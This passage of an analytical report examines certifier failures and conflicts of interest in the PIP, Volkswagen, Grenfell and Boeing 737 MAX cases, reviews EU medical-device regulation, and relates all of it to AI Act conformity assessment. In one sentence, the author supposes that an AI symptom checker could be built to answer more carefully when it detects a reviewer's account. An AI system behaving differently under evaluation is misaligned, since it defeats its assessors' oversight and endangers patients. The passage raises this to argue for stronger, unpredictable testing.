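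They think a contract claim under German law would fail again, since an AI provider hires a notified body to get its product onto the market. They consider a tort claim possible, because the assessment rules in Annex VII exist partly to protect individuals. Proving it would be hard, because someone whom a biometric system misidentifies may never see its CE marking, let alone find out what the notified body overlooked.

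Their main argument for liability to victims is that, without it, a cautious assessor who is unsure will lean towards approval. If a notified body negligently refuses a sound system, the provider can sue it for lost profits. If it negligently approves a dangerous one and the victims have no claim, the mistake costs it much less. Winau and colleagues expect this bias to matter especially for AI, because assessors have to decide for themselves what vague requirements, such as representative training data, mean in each case.

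They support the argument with a model in which some notified bodies test properly and others hand out "courtesy certificates" without testing. Customers can't tell them apart. Competition pushes fees down, and the careful bodies, which have higher costs, go out of business. Liability and fines can reverse this. A careless body stays in the market only if its fee c is at least

(1 − α) × (h + s) × ϑ,

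where α is the share of providers whose products comply anyway, h the damages, s the fine and ϑ the chance of discovery. Suppose the fee is €40,000, one product in five is defective, and damages and fines together come to €1 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, a courtesy certificate costs the body €20,000 on average, and it makes a profit. With a 25% chance it costs €50,000, and the body loses money.

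The approval inequality omits the factor 1 − α because it assumes that the certifier already knows of a fault. A certifier that has tested nothing escapes liability whenever the product happens to be sound, so honest clients make careless certification less risky. The model also overstates how reliable liability is, because it assumes that victims and authorities always pursue their claims once they know of a wrong certificate. As Winau and colleagues point out, lawsuits deter only if affected people can recognise that the system is defective. Fines may work better for hidden faults, if the authorities look for them.

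Even a strict liability rule for notified bodies would cover few AI systems, since providers may assess most high-risk uses themselves. If the developer of a self-assessed symptom checker went bankrupt, as PIP did, a patient who had followed its advice would have no notified body to sue. The patient might seek compensation from the large provider whose store had given the app a safety badge. The German judges rejected a contract claim against TÜV partly because its work was invisible to patients and the CE marking was not a special seal of quality. A court might treat a store badge differently because it is meant to be seen by customers and win their trust, but the PIP judgments do not settle that question.

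## Certification failures in cars, buildings and aircraft

The PIP case involved one manufacturer and one notified body. The failures involving Volkswagen's diesel cars, Grenfell Tower's cladding and the Boeing 737 MAX were larger, and each led to an official inquiry. For the cars and the aircraft, public authorities issued the certificates but relied on work the manufacturer did or paid for.

These three cases can show how a certifier comes to approve a dangerous product, but not how often that happens. They were chosen because certification failed, and correct certifications do not lead to inquiries. The three inquiries could have reached the same findings whether certifiers had approved a hundred products or a million.

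### Volkswagen and EU type approval

Before a car maker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve a sample of it, a procedure called type approval. For exhaust gases, this used to mean a laboratory test in which the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The maker could apply in any member state, and the approval was valid in all the others. The maker also chose and paid the testing firm, known as a technical service.

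In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. EU law already banned such "defeat devices".

Other makers' cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry that December, which noted large discrepancies for most diesel cars (European Parliament, 2017). It said the Commission and the member states had known about the gap for more than a decade. Yet no national authority suspected or searched for defeat devices, and all ran only the standard tests, the Lithuanian news site L24 reported. The result was 29 million dirty diesel cars and vans, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (*Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing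 regulator*).

Volkswagen's deception explains why its cars passed the test. It doesn't explain why the authorities kept relying on a test whose results they knew to be unrealistic. An authority could have put portable equipment in a car and driven it on a road, as researchers at West Virginia University had done in the United States. National authorities had reasons not to look, since a strict one might lose applications to its neighbours and upset a large employer at home. But those incentives don't prove that any official acted on them. (Parliament was also judging rules that it had helped to write, and it directed its criticism at the Commission and the member states.)

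In April 2017, European Commissioner Karmenu Vella told the European Parliament that the system "was not fit for purpose" (European Parliament, 2017). Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* called for tests on real roads under a wide range of temperatures, speeds and altitudes. Parliament also voted for more independent type-approval testing and stricter checks on cars already in use, according to *Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* (EUbusiness, 2017).

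The type-approval regulation that followed in 2018 has applied since September 2020. It requires member states to test cars already on sale, and it lets the Commission run its own tests, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. In the approval inequality, these measures mostly raise the chance of discovery and the penalty for being caught. Makers can still choose which member state they apply in. The inquiry committee had backed a new EU agency to oversee approvals, but the regulation did not create one.

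### The cladding and insulation of Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower with Reynobond 55 PE panels, made by Arconic. Each panel had a core of polyethylene, which burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The insulation behind the panels, mostly Celotex RS5000 with some Kingspan K15, was also combustible.

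The United Kingdom was still in the EU, so EU rules on construction products applied. Where a European standard covered a product, the maker had to declare its performance, including its fire class, and apply the CE marking. The marking did not mean that the product was safe on a tall building. National building rules determined where builders could use each fire class, and England's guidance also accepted an older British rating for surfaces, Class 0.

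Makers therefore bought private certificates to persuade architects and building inspectors. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified Reynobond and K15. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents local councils' building inspectors, certified RS5000 and K15. The makers chose and paid both bodies. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report of September 2024 called such certificates "a powerful marketing tool". Customers treated these private labels as proof of safety, as they do the badge in an AI provider's store.

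Builders could rivet Reynobond panels flat to a wall or fold them into trays called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. The trade magazine Inside Housing reported that in European fire tests the riveted panels achieved class B, while the cassettes burned so violently that the laboratory could not classify them. Arconic dismissed the cassette result as a "rogue result" without repeating the test, and widely sold the panels as class B. In 2006 it asked the BBA for a certificate showing Class 0, a rating it had never obtained for the panels on sale in Britain. The BBA issued the certificate in 2008 without having seen the cassette result.

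The insulation makers misled buyers in other ways. Kingspan relied for years on a 2005 fire test of an older version of its K15 insulation. Celotex had its product tested in 2014 at the Building Research Establishment, a private laboratory, on a model wall with fire-resistant boards at the critical points. The test report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry concluded that the laboratory had been complicit.

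The Grenfell Tower Inquiry accused the makers of "systematic dishonesty" but also blamed the certifiers. It found that the BBA was incompetent, did not follow its own checks, and was too willing to accommodate customers. The BBA failed to reconcile its need to attract and keep those customers with the rigour that users of its certificates expected. LABC accepted makers' claims without proper scrutiny. The inquiry also criticised the UK's national accreditation body, whose supervision of the certifiers had not solved the problem.

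In 2018 the UK government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall residential buildings, which made certificates matter less there. The inquiry later recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. The government is setting up the regulator but will not give it those two tasks, because this would create "a new conflict of interest", according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Inside Housing explains the concern that one body would both test products and judge whether the tests were adequate. Private companies will therefore continue to certify products.

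The government's objection is reasonable, since a regulator would be reluctant to expose its own mistakes, but acting on it leaves the commercial conflict of interest in place. Two separate public bodies, one to test and one to supervise, could avoid both conflicts, though public agencies can also approve products carelessly, as happened with Energy Star.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case is the closest of the three to an AI provider certifying itself, because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

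Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing added because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second before the pilots lost control.

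US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing held this role. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them. Before a 2005 reform, the FAA appointed such delegates individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Afterwards, delegates went through Boeing managers to reach the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the experts received.

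The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, and their language is sometimes partisan, but they quote many internal documents. They report that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and only six were senior engineers.

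Delegates raised two concerns about MCAS, but neither reached the FAA. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, one delegate questioned whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. A delegate also asked how false sensor readings would affect MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the question.

Several delegates also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The delegates did not report the result because no rule required them to.

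At other times, delegates went along with the company. In 2013, one delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the committee that the team had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff responded that the same record limits the name to internal use.

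In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are troubling, but they do not show whether Boeing was unusual, because the committee examined no other manufacturer's delegates.

The FAA also made mistakes. When Boeing gave MCAS more power in March 2016, it did not notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots knew about the increase but did not tell their colleagues, and another FAA office, unaware of the increase, let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety matters, including the 737 MAX's rudder cables. The FAA earned no fee from Boeing, so the pressure on it came from other sources. In an FAA survey, 56% of the certification staff who replied thought outside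 pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the wider safety organisation took part.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, commercial pressure to compete with Airbus, and the FAA's delegation of too much certification work to Boeing. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were inadequate, as the committee also concluded.

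Delegation alone does not make crashes common. The FAA had used it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did most of the certification work. That record cannot prove delegation is safe, since many other things protect passengers and the US figure leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

The case also weakens the argument that a company with a valuable brand will certify itself carefully. Few certifiers have ever had as much to lose as Boeing, and regulators grounded its new aircraft for well over a year. However, the approval inequality does not describe Boeing's behaviour very well, because the company's managers may have sincerely believed that pilots would cope. Commercial pressure can make such a belief convenient, and even an enormous potential loss does little to deter managers who see no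 danger.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to resume approving individual delegates, protected those delegates from interference by their supervisors, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. Company experts still take part in certification, but these changes make it harder for the company to keep their concerns internal.

### Europe's reliance on the American approval

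The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the 737 MAX in the same month as the FAA. An EU-US agreement limited how much of the American work EASA repeated. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency concentrated on new features that had been pointed out to it, new compliance problems and differences between European and American rules. It looked closely at the engines, the new cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers on the wings, but nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical.

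Europe's approval therefore added less assurance than it might seem to. If two assessors each miss 10% of dangerous faults independently, together they will miss only 1%. But the second assessor will usually miss whatever the first missed if it looks only where the first tells it to.

After the second crash, the agency decided to draw its own conclusions. About 20 experts worked on the aircraft for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They reviewed the changes to MCAS and then the rest of the flight controls, audited Boeing and a supplier, and ran their own simulator and flight tests. The agency still relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case, because the pandemic restricted access to Boeing's simulator.

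The review found faults beyond MCAS. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved, without a command, the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. EASA's pilots also got simulator results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. The agency banned certain precision approaches because Boeing had not adequately tested what would happen if sensors failed during them.

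EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods were "not an isolated case". It approved the 737 MAX's return to service in January 2021 after requiring new software, wiring changes and extra pilot training. The software now stops any nose-down command that the crew could not easily correct by hand. The comparison shows that certification had left faults that an assessor could find by examining the aircraft itself. It does not show how much EASA's independence mattered, because the agency had far more reason to search after two crashes than before them.

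### Deceived, unskilled and compliant assessors

An assessor can approve a dangerous product because the maker deceived it, because it lacks the skill to recognise the danger, or because it goes along with what the maker wants. I call this last kind of assessor compliant. All three causes can be present in one case, but they need different remedies:

| Assessor | Clearest example | Remedy that addresses the cause | Remedy that does little |
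|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Authorities testing Volkswagen's cars | Tests the maker cannot recognise or predict | Changing who pays |
| Unskilled | The BBA | Better staff, training and supervision | Random assignment |
| Compliant | The laboratory that tested Celotex's insulation | Taking choice and payment away from the maker | More technical training |

Volkswagen's software would have fooled even an honest laboratory that the government chose and paid. Road tests work better because the maker has less control over the conditions. The developer of a symptom checker could cheat in a similar way by making it answer more carefully whenever it detected a reviewer's account. Assessors would then need ordinary accounts and questions that the developer had not seen, whoever was paying them.

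Independence doesn't help much if the assessor lacks skill. If a regulator assigned certifiers to cladding makers by lottery, the certifiers would no longer have a reason to please their customers, but one that didn't understand fire tests would still write a misleading certificate. The FAA's office for Boeing had a milder version of this problem because some of its engineers had little certification experience. Remedies for missing skill can also reduce independence. Delegating the work to Boeing brought in people who knew the aircraft well, but it made the checks depend on Boeing's employees.

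Expert certifiers can still give in to the companies they assess. The laboratory that tested Celotex's insulation knew a great deal about fire, and the FAA managers who sided with Boeing had advice from their own experts. The remedies tested in Gujarat are best suited to this problem, because auditors there already knew how to measure pollution. But the FAA did not depend on Boeing for fees, so changing who pays would not have removed the pressure on its managers.

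The role of the type-approval authorities is harder to judge. Volkswagen deceived them about its software, but they already knew that laboratory tests understated emissions and did little about it. They may have lacked the means to investigate, or they may have preferred not to annoy car makers. The reason matters for the remedy, because a bigger budget would fix only the first problem, but it is harder for an inquiry to establish than what officials knew.

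Boeing's delegates had the skill to see several of the problems, and nobody had deceived them about those. Their warnings failed because Boeing could dismiss the warnings without telling the FAA. An AI provider's reviewers are in a weaker position because they have no duty to represent a regulator and, for most high-risk uses under the AI Act, no outside authority has to approve the product before sale. If a reviewer finds that a symptom checker tells people with chest pain to rest at home, and a manager overrules the finding, better training will not help. The reviewer needs a protected way to report the finding to someone outside the company who can stop the sale.

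## Official inspections of medical device certifiers and the reform that followed

Routine inspections, unlike public inquiries, can cover certifiers that nobody has accused of anything. Before the PIP scandal, each EU country supervised its own notified bodies, even though a certificate from any of them allowed a device to be sold throughout the EU. In February 2012 the European Commission and the member states agreed on a plan to tighten controls, including by sending joint teams to assess notified bodies.

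### Joint assessments

In a joint assessment, European Commission inspectors and experts from other countries worked alongside the national authority that had designated the notified body. The first round began in early 2013 and was voluntary, before the law required such assessments. By May 2014 the teams had assessed notified bodies in 22 of the 23 countries that had any, according to the Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). The Commission counts 25 assessments by the end of the round that November. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so the teams assessed roughly a third of them.

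Inspectors found between 5 and 20 breaches of the requirements at every notified body. In about half of the countries, between one and six of the breaches were major. Most often, notified bodies could not show that their staff were qualified, did not review manufacturers' clinical evidence thoroughly enough, or sampled the technical files of medium-risk devices poorly. Only five of the 22 notified bodies assessed in the first year had inspected any manufacturer without notice. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so, for instance in their contracts, but had not used it.

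All the inspected notified bodies had to correct their faults to keep their designation. In serious cases the authorities suspended a body or narrowed the range of devices it could certify, and one body lost its designation. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, counted at least five sanctioned bodies among the first twelve inspected. Member states had also rechecked their own notified bodies in 2012, and at least eight countries took corrective measures or narrowed designations as a result. Several more notified bodies withdrew during 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them. *Intensified surveillance of medical devices*, a page by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, attributes some departures to the stricter requirements. Some of these bodies may have expected to fail, while others may have had too little device business to justify the expense.

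In one follow-up, reviewers checked 689 certificates from a single notified body, and 45 were suspended and 18 withdrawn, the news site EU Reporter wrote in 2014. This recheck is the closest equivalent in these inspections to the back-checks in Gujarat. The combined rate of about 9% is probably too high for notified bodies in general, since the authorities ordered such rechecks only where they thought them necessary. A suspension can also mean that a file was incomplete, not that the device was dangerous.

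Joint assessments became compulsory in late 2013 for any notified body seeking a new or renewed designation. One of the first five ended with the refusal of a new applicant.

### How much the inspections reveal

These inspections are very strong evidence about certifiers' procedures, because the inspectors could read personnel files, contracts and assessment records, which undercover reporters never see. They also found similar faults across more than 20 countries, so a few rogue certifiers cannot explain the results. The number of breaches is less informative, because experienced inspectors nearly always find something and can count one fault as three. Inspectors found major breaches in half of the countries, but this does not imply that half of all notified bodies had them, because the inspected bodies were not a random sample.

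The inspection findings do not show how safe the devices were. A notified body may employ an excellent assessor whose qualifications it cannot prove, and complete files do not prevent it from approving a defective hip implant. To estimate how many approvals were wrong, the inspectors would have had to reassess a random sample of approved devices.

The motive behind the faults is just as uncertain. Weak reviews of clinical evidence could come from a lack of skill or a wish to save money or please the client. The failure to use the right to visit without notice looks more like commercial caution, because such visits annoy customers. But in autumn 2012 only about half of the member states were asking their notified bodies to make these visits, and others were waiting for a formal recommendation from the Commission, which came in September 2013. By the following April, most of the 42 notified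 bodies at a meeting in Brussels said that they were testing unannounced audits or already carrying them out. They were describing their own conduct, and there were no reliable figures, but pressure from supervisors seems to have changed their behaviour within months, while manufacturers continued to choose and pay them.

Notified bodies also acted against some paying customers. They withdrew more than 1,000 certificates in 2014, for reasons that included major breaches and manufacturers' refusal to be audited, according to a Team-NB survey described in SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015). Without comparable figures for earlier years, we cannot tell whether they had become stricter.

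### What the 2017 regulation requires of notified bodies

The Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, turned most of these findings into legal duties. Annex VII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires notified bodies to assign qualified and experienced staff to every assessment and to examine the manufacturer's clinical evidence in detail. That evidence includes any claim that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, such as the claim the mandarin net dossier relied on.

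Several rules govern how notified bodies win business. They must document their fees, and they may not advertise their assessments as quicker, easier or less strict than a competitor's. The sales pitches that the BMJ's reporters heard in 2012 would break this rule. Notified bodies must sign contracts directly with the manufacturer, not through a partner firm. They must also record refused and withdrawn applications in a system open to other notified bodies, so a manufacturer cannot quietly take a rejected product elsewhere. The regulation restates the older ban on consultancy for clients in more detail, and forbids notified bodies to link assessors' pay to the results of their assessments.

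Notified bodies must also carry out unannounced audits and check that sampled devices match their technical documentation, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to deceive them. Where a critical raw material might be substituted, the Commission's 2013 recommendation had already asked auditors to compare the amount the manufacturer bought with the number of products it made, a check that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

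Notified bodies must rotate the members of their assessment teams, and the people who do an assessment cannot make the final decision. For some high-risk devices, including certain implants, a panel of independent experts may review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence before the body issues a certificate, but the panel's opinion is not binding. Joint teams assess each notified body before its designation and again every few years.

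| Duty | Effect on the conflict of interest | Effect on competence |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff and clinical expertise | None | Direct |
| No consultancy, no pay linked to verdicts | Removes side income and personal rewards | None |
| Documented fees, no advertising of leniency | Makes it harder to compete on leniency | None |
| Refusals visible to other notified bodies | Makes it harder to shop for approval | None |
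| Rotation and a separate final decision | Loosens ties with the client | Some, through a second opinion |
| Unannounced audits and product sampling | Little, though deception becomes harder | Better evidence |
| Expert panels | Adds reviewers the maker did not choose | Direct |
| Repeated joint assessment | Raises the chance of discovery | Direct |

None of these duties changes who chooses or pays the notified body. In the approval inequality, they remove part of the gain from a false approval (m) and raise both the chance of discovery (p) and the loss that follows (L), because a notified body can lose its designation. The rule on pay protects individual assessors, but their employer still earns more when it keeps the client.

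Supervision also remains uneven. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that national authorities oversee notified bodies without direct central control, and that the number of breaches raised during designation varies significantly between countries. Manufacturers tended to think notified bodies' practices had become less uniform than under the old rules. If they are right, manufacturers may still be able to find a lenient notified body.

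### Fewer notified bodies, higher costs and long waits

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2013 to 51 in October 2025, six of them new. In a survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its partners counted 53, including those that assess only laboratory diagnostics. Designation took 1,041 days on average, though it took 745 for the most recent applicant.

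Manufacturers usually wait 6 to 18 months for a certificate covering only their quality management system, and 13 to 24 months for one that also covers the product. The Commission attributes this time about equally to manufacturers and notified bodies. Of the notified bodies surveyed, 71% said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate.

The evaluation also collected average fees from notified bodies and average total costs from manufacturers, which include staff time and clinical data:

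| Certificate | Fee, first certificate | Fee, latest certificate | Total cost, first certificate | Total cost, latest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €43,417 | €48,968 | €641,878 | €882,988 |
| Product | €75,532 | €68,309 | €616,981 | €385,617 |

Only 14 to 56 manufacturers supplied each cost figure, and they had reason to stress the burden. Even so, the certifier's fee seems to be a small part of the total cost, about 6% for the latest quality management certificates and 18% for the latest product certificates. Most of the money goes into producing the evidence, which a strict assessor would demand no matter who paid the fee.

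Notified bodies charge an average of €23,469 a year to maintain a quality management certificate. Over the maximum term of five years, this comes to about €117,000, more than twice the fee for issuing the certificate. They receive this income only if they grant approval, so charging for assessments in advance would leave most of their financial interest in approval in place.

The shortage of notified bodies may have temporarily reduced the conflict of interest. In the first years of the regulation, they had more applicants than they could handle, so they lost little income if one left. This is an inference from the theory, and the Commission did not test it. Manufacturers and others no longer regard capacity as a main problem for medical devices, so notified bodies may again have to compete for customers.

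Nobody knows how many devices the regulation has driven off the market, because the EU has never had a complete register of devices on sale. The Commission cites surveys by the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe. In 2022, more than half of the manufacturers surveyed planned to reduce their product ranges. In 2024, only 52% intended to bring their orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients, under the new rules, and 29% planned to transfer none. These are plans reported by companies that wanted the rules relaxed. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities if an interruption in supply could harm patients. The evaluation counted 40 warnings, far fewer than the surveys might suggest, but about a third were for devices with no alternative.

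The EU feared shortages, so it extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. By October 2024 manufacturers had filed 28,069 applications under the regulation, and notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates.

This slow transition makes it hard to say whether devices have become safer. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, but most devices in use still came from the old system, and the Commission could not tell whether the rise reflected more harm or better reporting. It also noted that no major safety crisis had occurred under the regulation. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the regulation has applied for five and a half years and PIP hid its fraud for more than seven.

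The figures on refusals don't settle the matter either. Of 1,149 refused applications, 55% fell outside the notified body's designation, 16% were incomplete and 13% misclassified the product. These are mostly reasons not to begin an assessment. A conflict of interest would matter more at the end of an assessment, when an assessor has found a fault and must decide whether to reject a paying customer's device.

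### Software moves to notified bodies

Under the 1993 directive, most stand-alone medical software was in class I, the lowest risk class, and its maker could declare conformity without outside review. Rule 11 of the new regulation ended that for most diagnostic and treatment software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now at least in class IIa, which requires a notified body. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule applies equally to AI and other software.

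Under this rule, a symptom checker that advises people with chest pain would normally need a certificate from a notified body, and there is a good case for putting it in one of the higher classes. But a product counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so an app sold as general health information may fall outside the regulation. Many older apps can also stay on sale without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028, if their makers declared them in class I before May 2021 and meet certain other conditions.

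Some of the new duties suit software better than others. A surprise visit to an app developer's office would reveal much less than one to an implant factory. Product sampling could work better, because an auditor can use the app through an ordinary subscription and compare its answers with those in the technical file. For classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies examine only some of a manufacturer's technical files at a time, though they must cover all its certified devices over the life of the certificate. An app that changes every few weeks could be quite different by the time the notified body examines its file.

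### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices, abolish the fixed five-year recertification cycle, create special routes for breakthrough products and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. Under these changes, manufacturers would still choose and pay their notified bodies.

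If fixed recertification ended, a notified body would have less renewal income to lose by being strict, but it would also have fewer occasions to discover an earlier mistake. The overall effect on the conflict of interest would depend on how closely it checked devices between the remaining reviews.

MedTech Europe (2026) argues that simpler rules are compatible with patient safety, and that better-targeted oversight would improve both. Patients can suffer from an unsafe device or from not having a device they need. Patient organisations told the Commission that they supported strict rules but wanted them to be proportionate, so as not to disrupt care. The International Diabetes Federation insists in *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) that safety must stay at the core of the reform. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi promised Parliament's health committee "no compromise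 on safety" (EU Reporter, *Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety*).

Team-NB (2026) coordinated about 50 experts from notified bodies in a joint response on topics such as EU-level governance and the expert panels. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of certifiers, is openly critical and warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose work if fewer devices needed a notified body, while MedTech Europe's members would save money.

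The health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. It kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and until then the 2017 rules apply.

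The proposal matters for AI partly because it would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. During the Digital Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to keep the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices and have the existing notified bodies for devices check them. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* welcomed this position. The TÜV-Verband's warning about exemptions concerns the same question.

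Changes to classification could matter even more. If the final text moved some symptom checkers back to class I, they would no longer need outside assessment under device law and would therefore lose their high-risk status under Annex I of the AI Act. Once again, only their developers would assess them before sale.

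## Statistical comparisons of certified products

Statistical studies look at how many bad products certifiers have let through, which inspectors cannot learn from files that show how a certifier works. Researchers count the recalls, failed tests or unsafe websites among many certified products. Where they can, they compare the result with a group that had a different kind of assessor or none at all. These studies cover far more approvals than undercover reporters or judges could examine. But the researchers cannot decide who assesses what, as researchers in Gujarat could, so the groups they compare usually differ in other ways too.

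### Medical devices in the EU and the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, reviews medical devices itself. The EU leaves this work to paid certifiers called notified bodies. If such certifiers are laxer than a public regulator, devices should cause more problems in Europe.

Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011), in *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, found no sign of this. They worked for the Boston Consulting Group. AdvaMed, an association of device makers, paid for the study. The EU had no public database of recalls, so they collected 849 safety notices from 2005 to 2009, about 60% as many as the 1,412 reports of major safety issues that national authorities had filed. After leaving out diagnostics and radiology, they judged 63 notices to be as serious as the FDA's Class I recalls, in which a device has a reasonable chance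 of causing serious harm or death. They multiplied this by 1.66 to allow for the missing notices and got 105 serious recalls, or 21 a year, about the same as the American figure.

Wolfe and Carome, who both worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, object in *Report critical of U.S. medical device approval process is flawed* that many of the consultancy's clients make medical devices. Their objection is a good reason to check the study, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

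The study's main weakness, which Davis and colleagues acknowledge, is that it lacks the number of devices on sale, without which recall counts mean little. Notified bodies did not publish their approvals, so nobody could calculate a European recall rate. Davis and colleagues expected that the EU had approved more devices than the United States, in which case equal counts would mean a slightly lower rate in Europe. That is plausible, but they had no data to confirm it.

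They also found that 46% of serious recalls in Europe and 45% in the United States had causes that a review before sale should catch, such as bad design. A system with twice as many recalls of every kind would have the same percentages, so these figures don't support their view that the two systems screen devices equally well.

Recall counts also depend on how hard people look for faults. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a review of 20 studies, cites a British count in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Most of the increase must have come from better reporting, since devices can hardly have become 12 times as dangerous in four years. Even a central database does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem. The FDA had received 679 reports about one model of heart defibrillator wire without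 identifying the fault.

Suppose that two countries each have 1,000 devices on sale, and that one of them approves devices more strictly and also searches harder for faults afterwards:

| | Lenient country | Strict country |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on sale | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous devices | 100 | 50 |
| Share of dangerous devices discovered | 20% | 60% |
| Recalls | 20 | 30 |

The strict country has half as many dangerous devices but 50% more recalls. If the lenient country had 1,500 devices on sale and nothing else changed, it would also have 30 recalls. The two countries would then look equally safe, as the EU and the United States did to Davis and colleagues, even though a device in the lenient country would be twice as likely to be dangerous. Recalls of medical devices that contain AI can be misread in the same way.

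Patient outcomes would be a better measure than recalls. But according to *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device registries, outcome data exist for only a small minority of devices, even high-risk ones.

### Devices that reached Europe first

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) first made a list of devices, which gave them the total they needed to calculate rates of safety problems. They searched press releases and other announcements for new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and found 309. They then looked for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

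Of the 232 devices that won approval in the EU first, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall. Of the 77 that won approval in the United States first, 11 (14%) did. After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for device type, company size, regulatory pathway and time, the EU-first devices had alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of the others. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2. The range is this wide because so few US-first devices had an alert or recall.

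Unequal reporting probably does not explain this gap. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that did not receive US approval during the study, so American doctors had little chance to report faults in them. European information was also harder to find. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an email in which a notified body says it works "on behalf of the manufacturer" and treats clinical data as commercially sensitive. Any alerts that Hwang and colleagues missed would therefore tend to make the EU-first devices look safer than they were.

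Confounding, where the groups differ in something else that also affects the outcome, is a more serious problem. In one estimate that Kramer and colleagues cite, serious recalls affected 0.85% of medical devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest review but only 0.16% of those that had taken an easier route. The FDA reserves its strictest review for the devices that carry the most risk, so the higher recall rate does not mean that strict review makes devices dangerous.

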